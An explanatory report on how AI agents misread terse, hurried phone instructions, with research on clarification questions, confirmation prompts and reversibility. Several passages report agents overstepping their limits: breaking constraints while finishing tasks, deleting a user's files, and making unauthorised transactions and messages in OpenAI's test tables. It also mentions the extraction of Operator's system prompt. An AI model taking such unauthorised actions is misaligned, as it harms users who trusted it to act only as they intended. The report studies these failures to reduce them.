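# Hurried and distracted instructions to AI agents, and how they are misread

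## How a hurried instruction becomes a wrong action

An acting agent is an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages, booking rides, buying things and deleting files, while an ordinary chatbot only replies. In 2026, people increasingly instruct acting agents from a phone, in a few typed or dictated words, under divided attention (while doing another task). Such instructions tend to leave things out, and keyboards and speech software sometimes change them. A misreading occurs when the agent acts on a meaning the user did not intend.

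A woman walking to a train types "cancel fri w sam, tell him sry" to an agent with access to her calendar and messages. She can't make Friday's lunch with her friend Sam, and she wants the agent to apologize to him and suggest a day next week. Those seven words would be enough for anyone who had heard her fretting about the lunch over breakfast.

The agent was not at breakfast. Suppose that her contacts include two Sams, a friend and a colleague, both men, so "him" doesn't show which one she means. On Friday she has a budget review with the colleague at ten, lunch with the friend at one, and a concert with the friend in the evening. The first half of her message could refer to any of four things: the review, the lunch, the concert, or, if "fri w sam" means everything she had planned with the friend that day, both the lunch and the concert. The apology in the second half could go out with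 or without an offer of another date, which makes eight possible readings, and she means only one of them.

The instruction is both ambiguous and underspecified. "Sam" is ambiguous because the word allows more than one meaning. The choice of event and the offer of a new date are underspecified because the instruction and its context leave out something the agent needs in order to act as the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) makes this distinction, treating ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a relation between a request and its context. The same seven words can therefore be adequate one day and inadequate the next. If the review and the concert were not in the calendar, "sam" would still fit two men in her contacts, but only one Friday event would involve either of them, and the agent could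 safely cancel it. An instruction can also be underspecified without being ambiguous. "Cancel Friday lunch with Sam from college and apologise" contains no ambiguous word, but it leaves open whether to suggest another day.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests missing and ambiguous information separately, found that missing information lowers an agent's success more. Agents often failed to finish the task when the goal was unclear, but when a constraint was unclear, they mostly finished the task and broke the constraint. The broken constraint is worse for someone who is not watching, because a finished task looks like a success.

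The third kind of error is a transmission error, in which the text that reaches the agent differs from what the user meant to type or say. The walker may have done nothing to cause it. Autocorrect might change "sam" to "pam", and she does have a Pam in her contacts. Or she dictates "don't cancel Friday with Sam", and the speech recognition software drops the first word, so the agent receives a clear instruction to do the opposite of what she said. A careful agent can discover from the calendar and contacts that there are two Sams, but "cancel Friday with Sam" is a complete sentence that shows no sign of a missing word. The context may still reveal a transmission error, as when a message about Pam refers to "him", but the agent has to check for errors in a message that appears to have none.

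### From intention to effect

The walker's meaning can be lost in a different way at each of the five steps between her intention and what happens on Friday. She puts her intention into words, the words reach the agent as text, the agent interprets the text, it turns that interpretation into a command to some piece of software, and the command takes effect.

At the first step, information is lost mostly because people leave out what they expect the listener to supply. How much they can safely leave out depends on common ground, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. The agent has the user's calendar entries, so it has much more to go on than a stranger would, but a list of three Friday events does not show which one she has been worrying about. Ambiguity and underspecification therefore both arise before any software has made a mistake.

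Transmission errors belong to the second step. Several programs may process the walker's typing or speech before it reaches the agent: autocorrect, a speech recogniser, and sometimes a dictation clean-up, in which a language model rewrites the transcript. Apple (2026) advertises dictation that returns "polished text", with capitalisation, punctuation and formatting added as the user speaks. Polished text is pleasant to read, but the polish may also remove a warning sign, because any reader would suspect an error in a ragged transcript but could easily miss a wrong name in a well-punctuated sentence.

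At the third step the agent settles on a reading, or declines to. She and colleagues define interpretation-level misalignment as committing to one of several plausible readings without asking. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets. It could also have rejected the request, notified the user or asked what to do, and nothing in the user's words favoured payment. Taken literally, this definition includes lucky guesses, since the choice was arbitrary even if it turned out right. Elsewhere the same paper defines misalignment as departure from what the user intended, which would exclude them. The two definitions give different results in the walker's situation. If the agent cancels the lunch on a hunch, the walker gets what she wanted, but people disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong.

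In the fourth step, the agent produces a tool call, the structured command by which it acts. A tool call specifies a function and a value for each of that function's parameters. The walker's message needs two calls: one removes a calendar event and takes the event's identifier, and the other sends a message and takes a recipient and a text. An agent that has understood her perfectly can still choose the wrong function, as when a user asks an agent to "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent calls the tool that sends money to Daniel. It can also choose the right function but fill in the wrong value, so that the apology goes to the colleague's number.

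Wrong values often come from an unclear target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on server and software maintenance, varying how clearly the instruction identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Unclear targets were the main cause of actions on the wrong thing, while cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect. Arranging lunch is very different from maintaining servers, but a request for lunch with "Sam" also has an unclear target if the user knows more than one Sam. It would be unwise to count on an agent to slow down just because the stakes are high.

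The last step, from tool call to effect, is easy to overlook because the agent seems to have finished. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates events that people tend to confuse: choosing a tool, executing it, changing something in the outside world, and giving the user what she wanted. Evidence of one does not establish the next. Suppose the calendar service removes the lunch from the walker's own calendar but leaves it in her friend's. The agent can truthfully report that the deletion went through, but the friend will still be at the restaurant at one.

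An agent can act on an instruction before the person has finished correcting it. People correct themselves mid-sentence, as in "cancel Friday with Sam, no, Thursday", and some newer voice systems begin to interpret a request, and even prepare an action, before the speaker has finished. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. They insist on keeping this boundary separate from the end of speech. A system detects the end of speech by judging whether the person has stopped talking, but it should cross the commitment boundary only when it has enough evidence to act. A walker who pauses to find her platform has stopped talking but may well not have finished her request. A similar problem occurs in typing, where "wait, thurs" can arrive a few seconds after the agent has cancelled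 Friday.

### Why a wrong action costs more than a wrong answer

If the walker had asked "what am I doing with Sam on Friday?" and received the colleague's budget review, she would have seen the mistake and asked again, losing a few seconds. A person reads a chatbot's text before it affects anything else, and She and colleagues attribute agents' greater risk to the loss of that review. An agent may move money, send email or change files without the user noticing at once, and some of those effects are permanent.

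Suppose the agent picks the wrong Sam. The colleague receives an apology for missing a meeting that the walker intends to attend. If the calendar notifies the other participants, they hear about it too. The walker can put the review back with one tap, but she can't take back a message the colleague has read, so she will have to send another to explain it. Meanwhile, the lunch is still on. A wrong action often involves two errors, because the agent does something it shouldn't have and also fails to do something the user now believes is taken care of. The second error can do more harm because she has stopped thinking about the task.

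A wrong action can do serious damage. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue of Meta posted an account of an agent called OpenClaw deleting her files after she had given it access to her email.

### Instructing agents from a phone in late 2026

Is the walker a realistic figure? The companies that sell these agents seem to have her in mind.

Some agents now take instructions through chat apps. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people talk to the company's Muse agent as they would message another person, in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can send email, book travel and fill in forms, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar product called "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer in the cloud. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 28 October announce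 that Pro users in the United States can begin texting their dot through iMessage or RCS, the ordinary messaging channels of iPhones and Android phones. The dot in the text thread has the same memory and app connections as the one in ChatGPT. A day earlier, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, including the ability to update calendar events. A text much like the walker's is therefore close to the product's intended use. But people write tersely to friends because they share so much context with them, and they may well do the same with an agent that shares less.

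Voice is the other main route. Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, in June 2026 and lists its public release on 14 September. It takes actions across apps, and people can reach it "on the go" by iPhone, Apple Watch, car display or earphones. Earphones have no screen on which to spot a wrong name. OpenAI's voice mode has been able to use connected apps since 23 September. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* separates this live conversation from dictation, which turns a single recording into text that the user can edit. A user who checks the dictated draft has a chance to catch a transmission error, such as "cancel" where she said "don't cancel". For people who reach ChatGPT by ordinary phone call, OpenAI recommends a quiet environment, which someone calling from a railway station is unlikely to have.

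Google has gone furthest in promoting the ability to do something else while an agent works. Its February preview, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), describes a user holding down the power button and asking Gemini, the company's assistant, to book a ride home or reorder a meal. Gemini then works in the background while the user keeps using the phone.

Agents also make phone calls. Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains that Gemini can dial a contact or a business on request, leaving the user to do the talking. Google tells people not to use it for emergency services. A newer feature, Call for Me, conducts the whole conversation. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it can work through automated menus, wait on hold and speak to whoever answers, while the user follows a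 live transcript and can take over. In September it was an early preview for paying subscribers in the United States with a Pixel 11 phone. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that users can have it order goods, make reservations or schedule appointments, and that Gemini tells the business it is an AI. It adds that Meta is testing something similar. During a call, an agent can pass a misread instruction on to another person. If it has the wrong Friday, for example, a restaurant employee may act on the mistake and give away the table.

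### Four views of what to do

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to a vague request into three groups: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of having noticed. Nobody defends the last of these as a policy. Some people think the agent should ask the user a clarification question, such as "which Sam?", before it acts. Others think it should infer the most likely meaning from the calendar, past behaviour and whatever else it has, and proceed, because a person running for a train has little attention to spare for questions. A third approach is to repair the message before the agent acts on it, through better speech recognition, better correction of typing, or a clean-up of the transcript. A fourth is to accept that some misreadings will get through and guard the action itself, either through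 confirmation, in which the user approves a stated action before the agent carries it out (as Meta has Muse do before it sends an email or buys something), or by making the action easy to undo.

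## Asking first, or inferring and proceeding

The walker's seven words have eight possible readings. People who want agents to ask first would have the agent reply "which Sam?" and wait. Those who want it to infer would have it check her calendar, reason that she is more likely to text an apology for canceling a lunch than a budget review, cancel the lunch and tell her what it did. Both groups can cite research on how people talk to each other, and even the same chapter.

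### The case for asking

People constantly check that they have understood each other, mostly without noticing. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call this grounding, because it turns what someone has said into common ground. In the presentation phase one person says something, and in the acceptance phase the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she says. "Yeah," says Alan, and only then does Barbara answer no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question when he finished his sentence, because Barbara hadn't yet understood it.

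Speakers and listeners don't expect understanding to be perfect. They try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for their present purpose, and they use special techniques when exact details matter. When operators at British directory enquiries read out a phone number, customers repeated it back more than 70% of the time. Names, addresses and sums of money call for the same care, and an agent needs values of this kind for its tool calls.

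Clark and Brennan also observe that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of a complaint. A nod is enough, and so is a reply that makes sense only if the listener understood. By this standard, "Done!" is a poor reply to the walker, because the agent could send it after acting on any of the eight readings. "Done, I've cancelled Friday with Sam" is hardly better, because it repeats her ambiguous words.

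The effort of checking what someone means depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have, such as whether the two people can see each other and whether a message arrives as its sender produces it. They also list eleven "costs" that vary between media, such as the effort of changing speakers. Across a breakfast table, a listener can look puzzled before the sentence is over, and the speaker can add "college Sam" without losing her thread. By text, each change of speaker takes more effort, and people try to do more in a single turn. Text does let the sender revise a message before sending it, but the walker didn't feel like revising hers. An agent can't give her a puzzled look as she writes, so it has to put its doubts into words.

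Researchers who build agents add that a misunderstanding may do damage before anyone can repair it. If Barbara had misunderstood Alan, her answer would probably have shown it, and he could have tried again. An agent that misunderstands may send an email that somebody reads before the user can correct it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that when instructions are vague, a premature tool call may cause an irreversible mistake. The user may get no warning either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a question about a company's tax losses when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A standard model combines the two and gives the result as the answer, without mentioning that the question was unclear.

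### The case for inferring

Conversation would be exhausting if listeners asked about every phrase that could mean two things. Clark and Brennan cite two maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice: speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), and they should, among other things, be brief (manner). By these maxims, there is nothing wrong with "cancel fri w sam", because a cooperative speaker leaves out whatever the listener can work out. The omission is also a clue, since the walker would probably have spelled out her meaning if a listener were unlikely to guess it.

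Real speakers are less tidy than Grice's maxims suggest. Under time pressure they abandon sentences, use placeholders such as "what's his name", and try out descriptions they aren't sure of. Clark and Brennan explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort: speaker and listener try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Offering a rough phrase and letting the listener help often takes less total work than composing a perfect one. In one of their examples, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra" in a questioning tone, the listener says "Yeah, Allegra", and the speaker carries on with the right name.

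This principle makes terse instructions normal, but it gives the case for inferring only part of what it needs. The wrong name did no harm because a listener was there to mend it with two words. Where a correction costs much more than that, a question may well be the option that takes the least work overall. The principle does support one habit without reservation. An agent's effort costs the walker very little, so the agent should search her calendar and old messages before it asks for any of her attention. (How well such records can replace a question is a separate matter.)

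People themselves also rarely seem to ask about ambiguous words. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a building task in the block-building video game Minecraft. One player could see the target structure but couldn't touch anything, and typed instructions for the other player to build it. The researchers combined earlier projects' annotations of ambiguous phrases and of players' clarification questions. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions and 40 ambiguous phrases of the kind they examined, but they found only one case in which such a phrase was even close to the subject of a later question.

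Much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an architect types "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" refers to. When the builders did ask questions, they usually asked about underspecification, where the instruction had left something out, rather than ambiguity. Examples include "what color blocks?" and "diagonally or nah?" They also often built first and then asked "like that?"

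Proceeding without asking sometimes led to extra work. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. Another asked for "the same thing on the other side" and got something that needed extensive revision. When Madge and colleagues gave language models the same conversations, the models sometimes asked the question that would have prevented this. For 16 ambiguous phrases about objects in the game, the human builders asked no relevant questions at the time, while Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, asked five. The comparison favors the models a little, since they were required to include a question if anything might be unclear. The models are also old, and the experiment didn't test whether their questions would have led to better buildings.

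The Minecraft conversations are good evidence that people infer when mistakes are minor and visible. A builder who guesses wrong wastes a few blocks, and the architect is watching and says so at once. The conversations are much weaker evidence that an agent should guess which Sam gets the walker's apology, because she has put her phone back in her pocket and is not watching.

### What OpenAI tells its models

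OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, favours inferring over asking for ordinary requests. The model should first try to fill a gap from context, files or the web. If doubt remains, it should usually make an attempt and state its assumption so the user can correct it. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should describe those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester. The spec lists the reply "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation.

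If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, however, the model should find out which team they mean, unless it remembers that they follow the San Francisco Giants. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ, but presumably one particular Rochester is a much safer guess than any one of the three teams called the Giants.

The advice becomes more cautious once the model can act. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. One of OpenAI's examples of a harmful assumption is sending an ex a text meant for someone's spouse. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not", the agent should lean towards asking before it does anything that would be harmful if it had misunderstood. That would help with the walker's dropped "don't" only if something else in her message or calendar suggested a mistake.

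OpenAI also separates actions that a request logically requires, which the agent should announce and then carry out, from actions that the request doesn't clearly imply, which the agent should confirm first. The walker asked for an apology, so the agent may send one once it knows who it's for. It should check with her before proposing Tuesday because she didn't mention another day, even though she would be pleased if it proposed Tuesday without checking.

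These pieces of advice don't have equal authority. The advice on when to ask is a "guideline", the weakest level, which a developer, a user or context alone can override. The duty to limit side effects is at the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. Under these rules, a developer may build an agent that hardly ever asks, but it must still take care with irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes agents filling in details for themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

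### When a question is worth its cost

The dispute is mostly about when an agent should ask, since hardly anyone thinks it should always or never ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used decision theory to settle this. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment without asking.

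Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then

expected value of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action).

The same calculation applies to asking and to doing nothing. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wanted, so the program should ask when the probability that the user wants the action falls between two thresholds. It should do nothing below the lower threshold and act above the higher one.

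An agent that has received an instruction already knows that the user wants something done, so a simplified rule can leave out the option of doing nothing. Let p now be the chance that the agent's reading is right, L the cost of a wrong action, and q the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting at once costs (1 − p)L on average, because the agent pays L only when it is wrong. Asking costs q either way. The agent should therefore ask when

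(1 − p)L > q,

or, rearranged, when p is below 1 − q/L.

If cancelling the wrong event would mean 20 minutes of phone calls for the walker and a question would take her one minute, then q/L is 1/20, and the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If she is running for a train, a question might be as bad for her as losing six minutes. That makes q/L 6/20, and the agent should ask only if it is less than 70% sure. If a mistake would instead lose her 300 minutes, perhaps because the agent would be cancelling a flight, the same six-minute question makes q/L 6/300 and raises the threshold to 98%. These figures are illustrative, and the real value of q depends on whether a busy person notices the question and can answer it.

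An agent that is 80% sure should therefore go ahead with the lunch but ask about the flight, even though the user is equally hurried in both cases. A user's hurry is a good reason to skip questions about small things, but it does little to justify guessing about large ones.

Horvitz noticed that a user's situation can raise or lower the threshold for acting. If she is deep in another task, an unwanted action bothers her more, so the program should be surer before it acts. But it should act on weaker evidence when she is rushed, because a failure to help then hurts her more. Many people using phones are both rushed and absorbed in something else, so one condition raises the threshold while the other lowers it.

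The agent can also apply the rule to each action separately. The walker can undo a deletion but not an apology, so the agent could delete the lunch right away, provided the calendar doesn't notify anyone, and hold the apology until she answers. OpenAI likewise advises agents to start on preliminary steps, where feasible, while they wait for a reply.

An agent can also avoid asking a question by doing less. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the user's calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly when the program is unsure. OpenAI similarly suggests making assumptions that would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. If the agent is confident that the walker means her friend, it could tell him that something has come up on Friday and that she is sorry and will be in touch. That message would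 work whether she meant the lunch, the concert or both.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. LookOut learned to estimate it from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If an agent puts p at 97% when it should be 70%, it will skip a one-minute question and lose six minutes on average in the 20-minute case. Transmission errors can make the rule fail completely, because an agent that never received the word "don't" may put p close to 1 and ask nothing.

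### Choosing what to ask

The simplified rule also assumes that a question removes all risk of a misreading. Many questions remove only part of it, so they are worth asking less often. If L is 20, q is 6 and a vague question halves the risk, the agent should ask only if it is less than 40% sure, compared with 70% for a question that removes all the risk.

Information gain is how much a question is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the eight readings of the walker's instruction are equally likely, the agent starts with three bits of uncertainty. Asking which event or events she means would remove two bits. "Should I suggest another day?" would remove one bit, because either answer rules out half the readings. "Which Sam?" would remove only about 0.8 bits on average, because six of the eight readings involve the friend.

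By this measure, asking about another day is better than asking about Sam, even though sending an apology to the wrong man is worse than failing to suggest a date. Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, whereas Horvitz's approach takes into account how bad each mistake would be. An agent that can ask only a few questions needs to consider both information gain and the harm a wrong guess would do.

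A real agent can't list every goal a user might have, so Deng and colleagues trained a small language model, called a clarifier, to produce informative questions directly. It works alongside the agent that carries out the task. The agent receives a deliberately vague instruction, makes a tool call and sees the result. The clarifier then reads the conversation and either writes a question or declines to. During training, it writes several candidate questions, and a simulated user who knows the true goal answers each one.

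To score a question, the researchers use the clarifier to calculate the probability of the true goal's text with and without the question and answer. The reward is the rise in log-probability, averaged over the goal's words and word fragments. Declining to ask scores zero, and a question that only adds confusion can score below zero. Training then makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely. The simulated user had to reveal information only in reply to a specific, relevant question, because otherwise the clarifier could have earned its reward by asking something generic.

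They tested the clarifier on τ-Bench, where agents handle tasks for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Across five agents, the clarifier asked an average of 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model with more than four times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate was 23%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. The researchers also trained a clarifier on another language model's assessments of its questions. With the smallest agent, that version did worse than no clarifier, which suggests that a judge can rate a question highly even when it doesn't help the agent.

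Letting the clarifier ask more questions improved success only up to about 16 questions per task, which is already far more than the walker would put up with. Deng and colleagues suspect that the extra conversation beyond that point distracted the agent.

The gain is modest, partly because these agents failed most tasks for other reasons. When the researchers gave the smallest agent the user's full goal at the outset, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%. With the clarifier it reached 17.8%, so better questions could have added little. A more capable agent might gain more, and one of the two strongest agents had the largest gain in the test, from 33.3% to 39.7%. But the airline results come from only 50 tasks, so each task accounts for two percentage points of the success rate.

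The test also differs from the walker's situation in a way that matters for the ask-first view, because the clarifier considers asking only after the agent has made a tool call. A search that returns nothing does no harm, and the error prompts a useful question, but if the call sends an apology to the colleague, it succeeds and the question comes too late. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers, and they conclude that a system should ask for clarification only when the expected information outweighs the burden on the user.

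### CIGAsk's two rewards

That method uses the same reward to train the model to ask informative questions and to recognize when not to ask. Li and colleagues teach the two skills separately. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model by trial and error on questions that have known answers. As in the τ-Bench work, a simulated user knows what the question was meant to ask. The model can request clarification up to three times before it answers, and it earns a basic reward for accuracy.

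A further reward, called counterfactual information gain, trains the model to ask informative questions. After each clarification question, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once without it. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, within fixed limits. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio is 3, its logarithm is about 1.1, and the reward is 0.33. If the user only repeats the original question, the ratio stays close to 1 and the reward is close to zero.

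The copy is frozen so that the measure stays the same while the model changes. When Li and colleagues let the model in training do its own scoring, it ended up asking about only 23% of ambiguous questions, and its answers were much worse.

The asymmetric ambiguity bonus teaches the model when to ask. Each training question is labeled ambiguous or clear. If the question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus or penalty for answering without asking.

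The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The results below are for different ways of using the same model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct answer.

| Approach | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
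| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Train on example dialogues only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking did worst, but this is weaker evidence against asking first than it seems, because an untrained model often asks vague questions. Given the two years of tax losses, a prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user restated the question, and the model got the answer wrong. The CIGAsk model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and got it right. When the prompted model could choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so it was poor at judging when it needed clarification.

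Li and colleagues then removed each reward in turn. Without the ambiguity bonus, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous questions. Without the information reward, it still asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. The trained model also asked fairly seldom on unfamiliar material, seeking clarification on 6% of the questions in one general-knowledge set and 9% in another.

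Even so, a busy user might find the model's requests for clarification tiresome. Only 16% of the PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. If that share holds in the test, then out of every 1,000 questions the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. The simulated user doesn't get annoyed and always answers accurately. Li and colleagues say they have yet to study noisier or human replies, or to test the method on models much larger than nine billion parameters. Training also requires someone to label each question as ambiguous or clear, which may be harder for instructions like the walker's, whose clarity depends on that day's calendar.

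The test contains no actions, so a wrong answer counts the same whatever the question is about, and so does the bonus. Taken alone, the bonus makes asking worthwhile whenever the chance that a question is ambiguous exceeds one in three, whether the question concerns a lunch or a flight. To use such a method in an agent that acts, a developer would have to make the penalty for not asking depend on what the agent is about to do.

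## Confirming actions and making them reversible

An agent asks a clarifying question only when it has doubts, and an agent that never received the walker's "don't" may have none. This is one reason to require confirmation of the action itself, however sure the agent is. If the agent must show her "Cancel lunch with Sam, Friday at one?" before it deletes anything, she has a chance to say no.

### Reading the instruction back

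Designers of telephone booking systems faced this problem decades ago, because speech recognition often got callers' words wrong. They distinguish explicit from implicit confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the system states its interpretation of the request and waits for a yes: "You want to cancel lunch on Friday. Is that right?" In implicit confirmation, it includes that interpretation in its next remark and carries on unless the caller objects: "Cancelling Friday's lunch. What should I tell Sam?"

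Explicit confirmation adds a turn every time. Implicit confirmation adds almost no time, but the system takes silence as agreement, and a caller who notices a mistake has to interrupt and explain it. This works tolerably on a phone line, where the caller is at least listening. If an agent texts the walker "Cancelling Friday's lunch now" while her phone is in her pocket, her silence doesn't mean she agrees, because she hasn't seen the message.

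Aviation and medicine rely on a stricter routine called read-back. Pilots repeat the safety-critical parts of a controller's clearance, such as the altitude and the runway, and the controller listens for errors and corrects them. When a doctor gives an order by phone, the nurse writes it down and reads it back, and the doctor confirms it. The person who gave the instruction checks it, because nobody else knows what the instruction was meant to be. Controllers and doctors also have a duty to listen to the read-back, but someone instructing an agent while walking has no such duty.

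Reading an instruction back to the person who gave it works well when the instruction is made of numbers and standard phrases, because the main danger then is a transmission error. Read-back is less useful for resolving ambiguity, so an agent also needs to say how it interprets the instruction.

### Showing the exact action

A preview shows the user what the agent is about to do, including the values it has filled in. Apple's Siri displays the transaction details when it asks someone to confirm a payment request. The walker's preview could show Sam's surname, the event and the full text of the apology, which are enough to tell all eight readings of her original message apart.

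Sometimes only one detail is in doubt. Apple's *requestConfirmation(for:dialog:view:)* describes how developers can ask the user to confirm a single value, so an app could check the recipient without asking the user to review everything else. A short prompt takes less reading, but it can't reveal mistakes in details it omits.

The tool call may not show every consequence either. For example, deleting a calendar event might email all the guests. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that online services offer agents a "dry run", which works out what a command would do without doing it. Some cloud-computing services already offer this to programmers. A dry run of the walker's deletion could add "Sam will receive a cancellation notice" to the preview.

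### When a confirmation is worth the interruption

A confirmation costs the user something every time, including the times when the agent was right. Let k be that cost and c the fraction of errors that the confirmation catches. As in Horvitz's rule for questions, p is the chance that the agent is right and L is the cost of a wrong action. Without a confirmation, errors cost (1 − p)L on average. The confirmation removes a fraction c of that loss, so it pays when

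k < (1 − p)cL.

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, a wrong action costs 20 minutes and a confirmation costs one. Errors then cost two minutes per action on average. A confirmation that catches 90% of them saves 1.8 minutes for the price of one, so it pays. A confirmation that catches 30% saves only 0.6 minutes, and the user would be better off without it. The break-even point is 50%. (The formula is slightly generous to confirmations, because a user who catches a mistake still has to put it right.)

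The value of c depends on whether the agent asks, the preview reveals the mistake, and the user notices it. If each happens 95% of the time, c is about 0.86. If the user notices only a third of the mistakes shown, c falls to 0.3, and a better preview alone can't raise it much. This approach therefore depends heavily on how carefully busy people check.

The same arithmetic explains why many products ask for approval only above some level of risk. If an error would waste 300 minutes, even a confirmation that catches 30% of errors saves nine minutes on average. If an error would waste five minutes, a confirmation that catches 90% saves less than half a minute, so the agent should act without asking.

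### What current products confirm

OpenAI told Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as putting an item in a shopping cart. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces these instructions, which the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted from the product in early 2025. A cart is easy to empty, and one confirmation request at the end can cover everything in it.

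OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) described a stricter measure for sites such as email and banking, called Watch Mode, in which the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This would prevent the walker's agent from sending an apology while her phone was in her pocket, but she would have to stay and watch, which defeats much of the purpose of handing over the task.

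Apple leaves part of the decision about when to confirm to app developers. The documentation for Apple's *requestConfirmation()* tells them to ask before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an Apple developer forum answer, says that the system also triggers confirmations through a "dynamic risk evaluation", and that developers can set their own. According to Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, Siri may automatically confirm actions with side effects, such as deletions, and may first ask which of several items the user means. The walker could therefore be interrupted twice, first with "Which Sam?" and then with "Delete this event?"

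Google provides a safety system for agents that operate a screen, which can classify a proposed action as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked. If an action requires confirmation, the developer's application must ask the user before going ahead. Google gives clicking "accept" on a cookie banner as an example of an action that may be risky, but a user in a hurry may resent being asked to confirm something so minor.

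OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask for confirmation when they should. OpenAI (2025) reported in May that a new version of Operator did so in 94% of cases, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction tested. In July, its system card for ChatGPT agent reported 91%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test, and at least 99.9% for critical actions such as payments and high-stakes messages. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported 98% to 100% for payments and high-stakes messages across its three new models, but 93% or 94% for confirmations in general, a figure that had barely changed over several generations of models. Cancelling lunch presumably belongs in the general category, where the agent fails to ask about one time in fifteen.

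These percentages measure only whether the agent asks for confirmation. An agent could score 100% and still prevent no errors if users approved every request without reading it.

### How many errors the prompts prevent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring the benefit. OpenAI gave its models tasks in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the workplaces contained similar-looking items, but every task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

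| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

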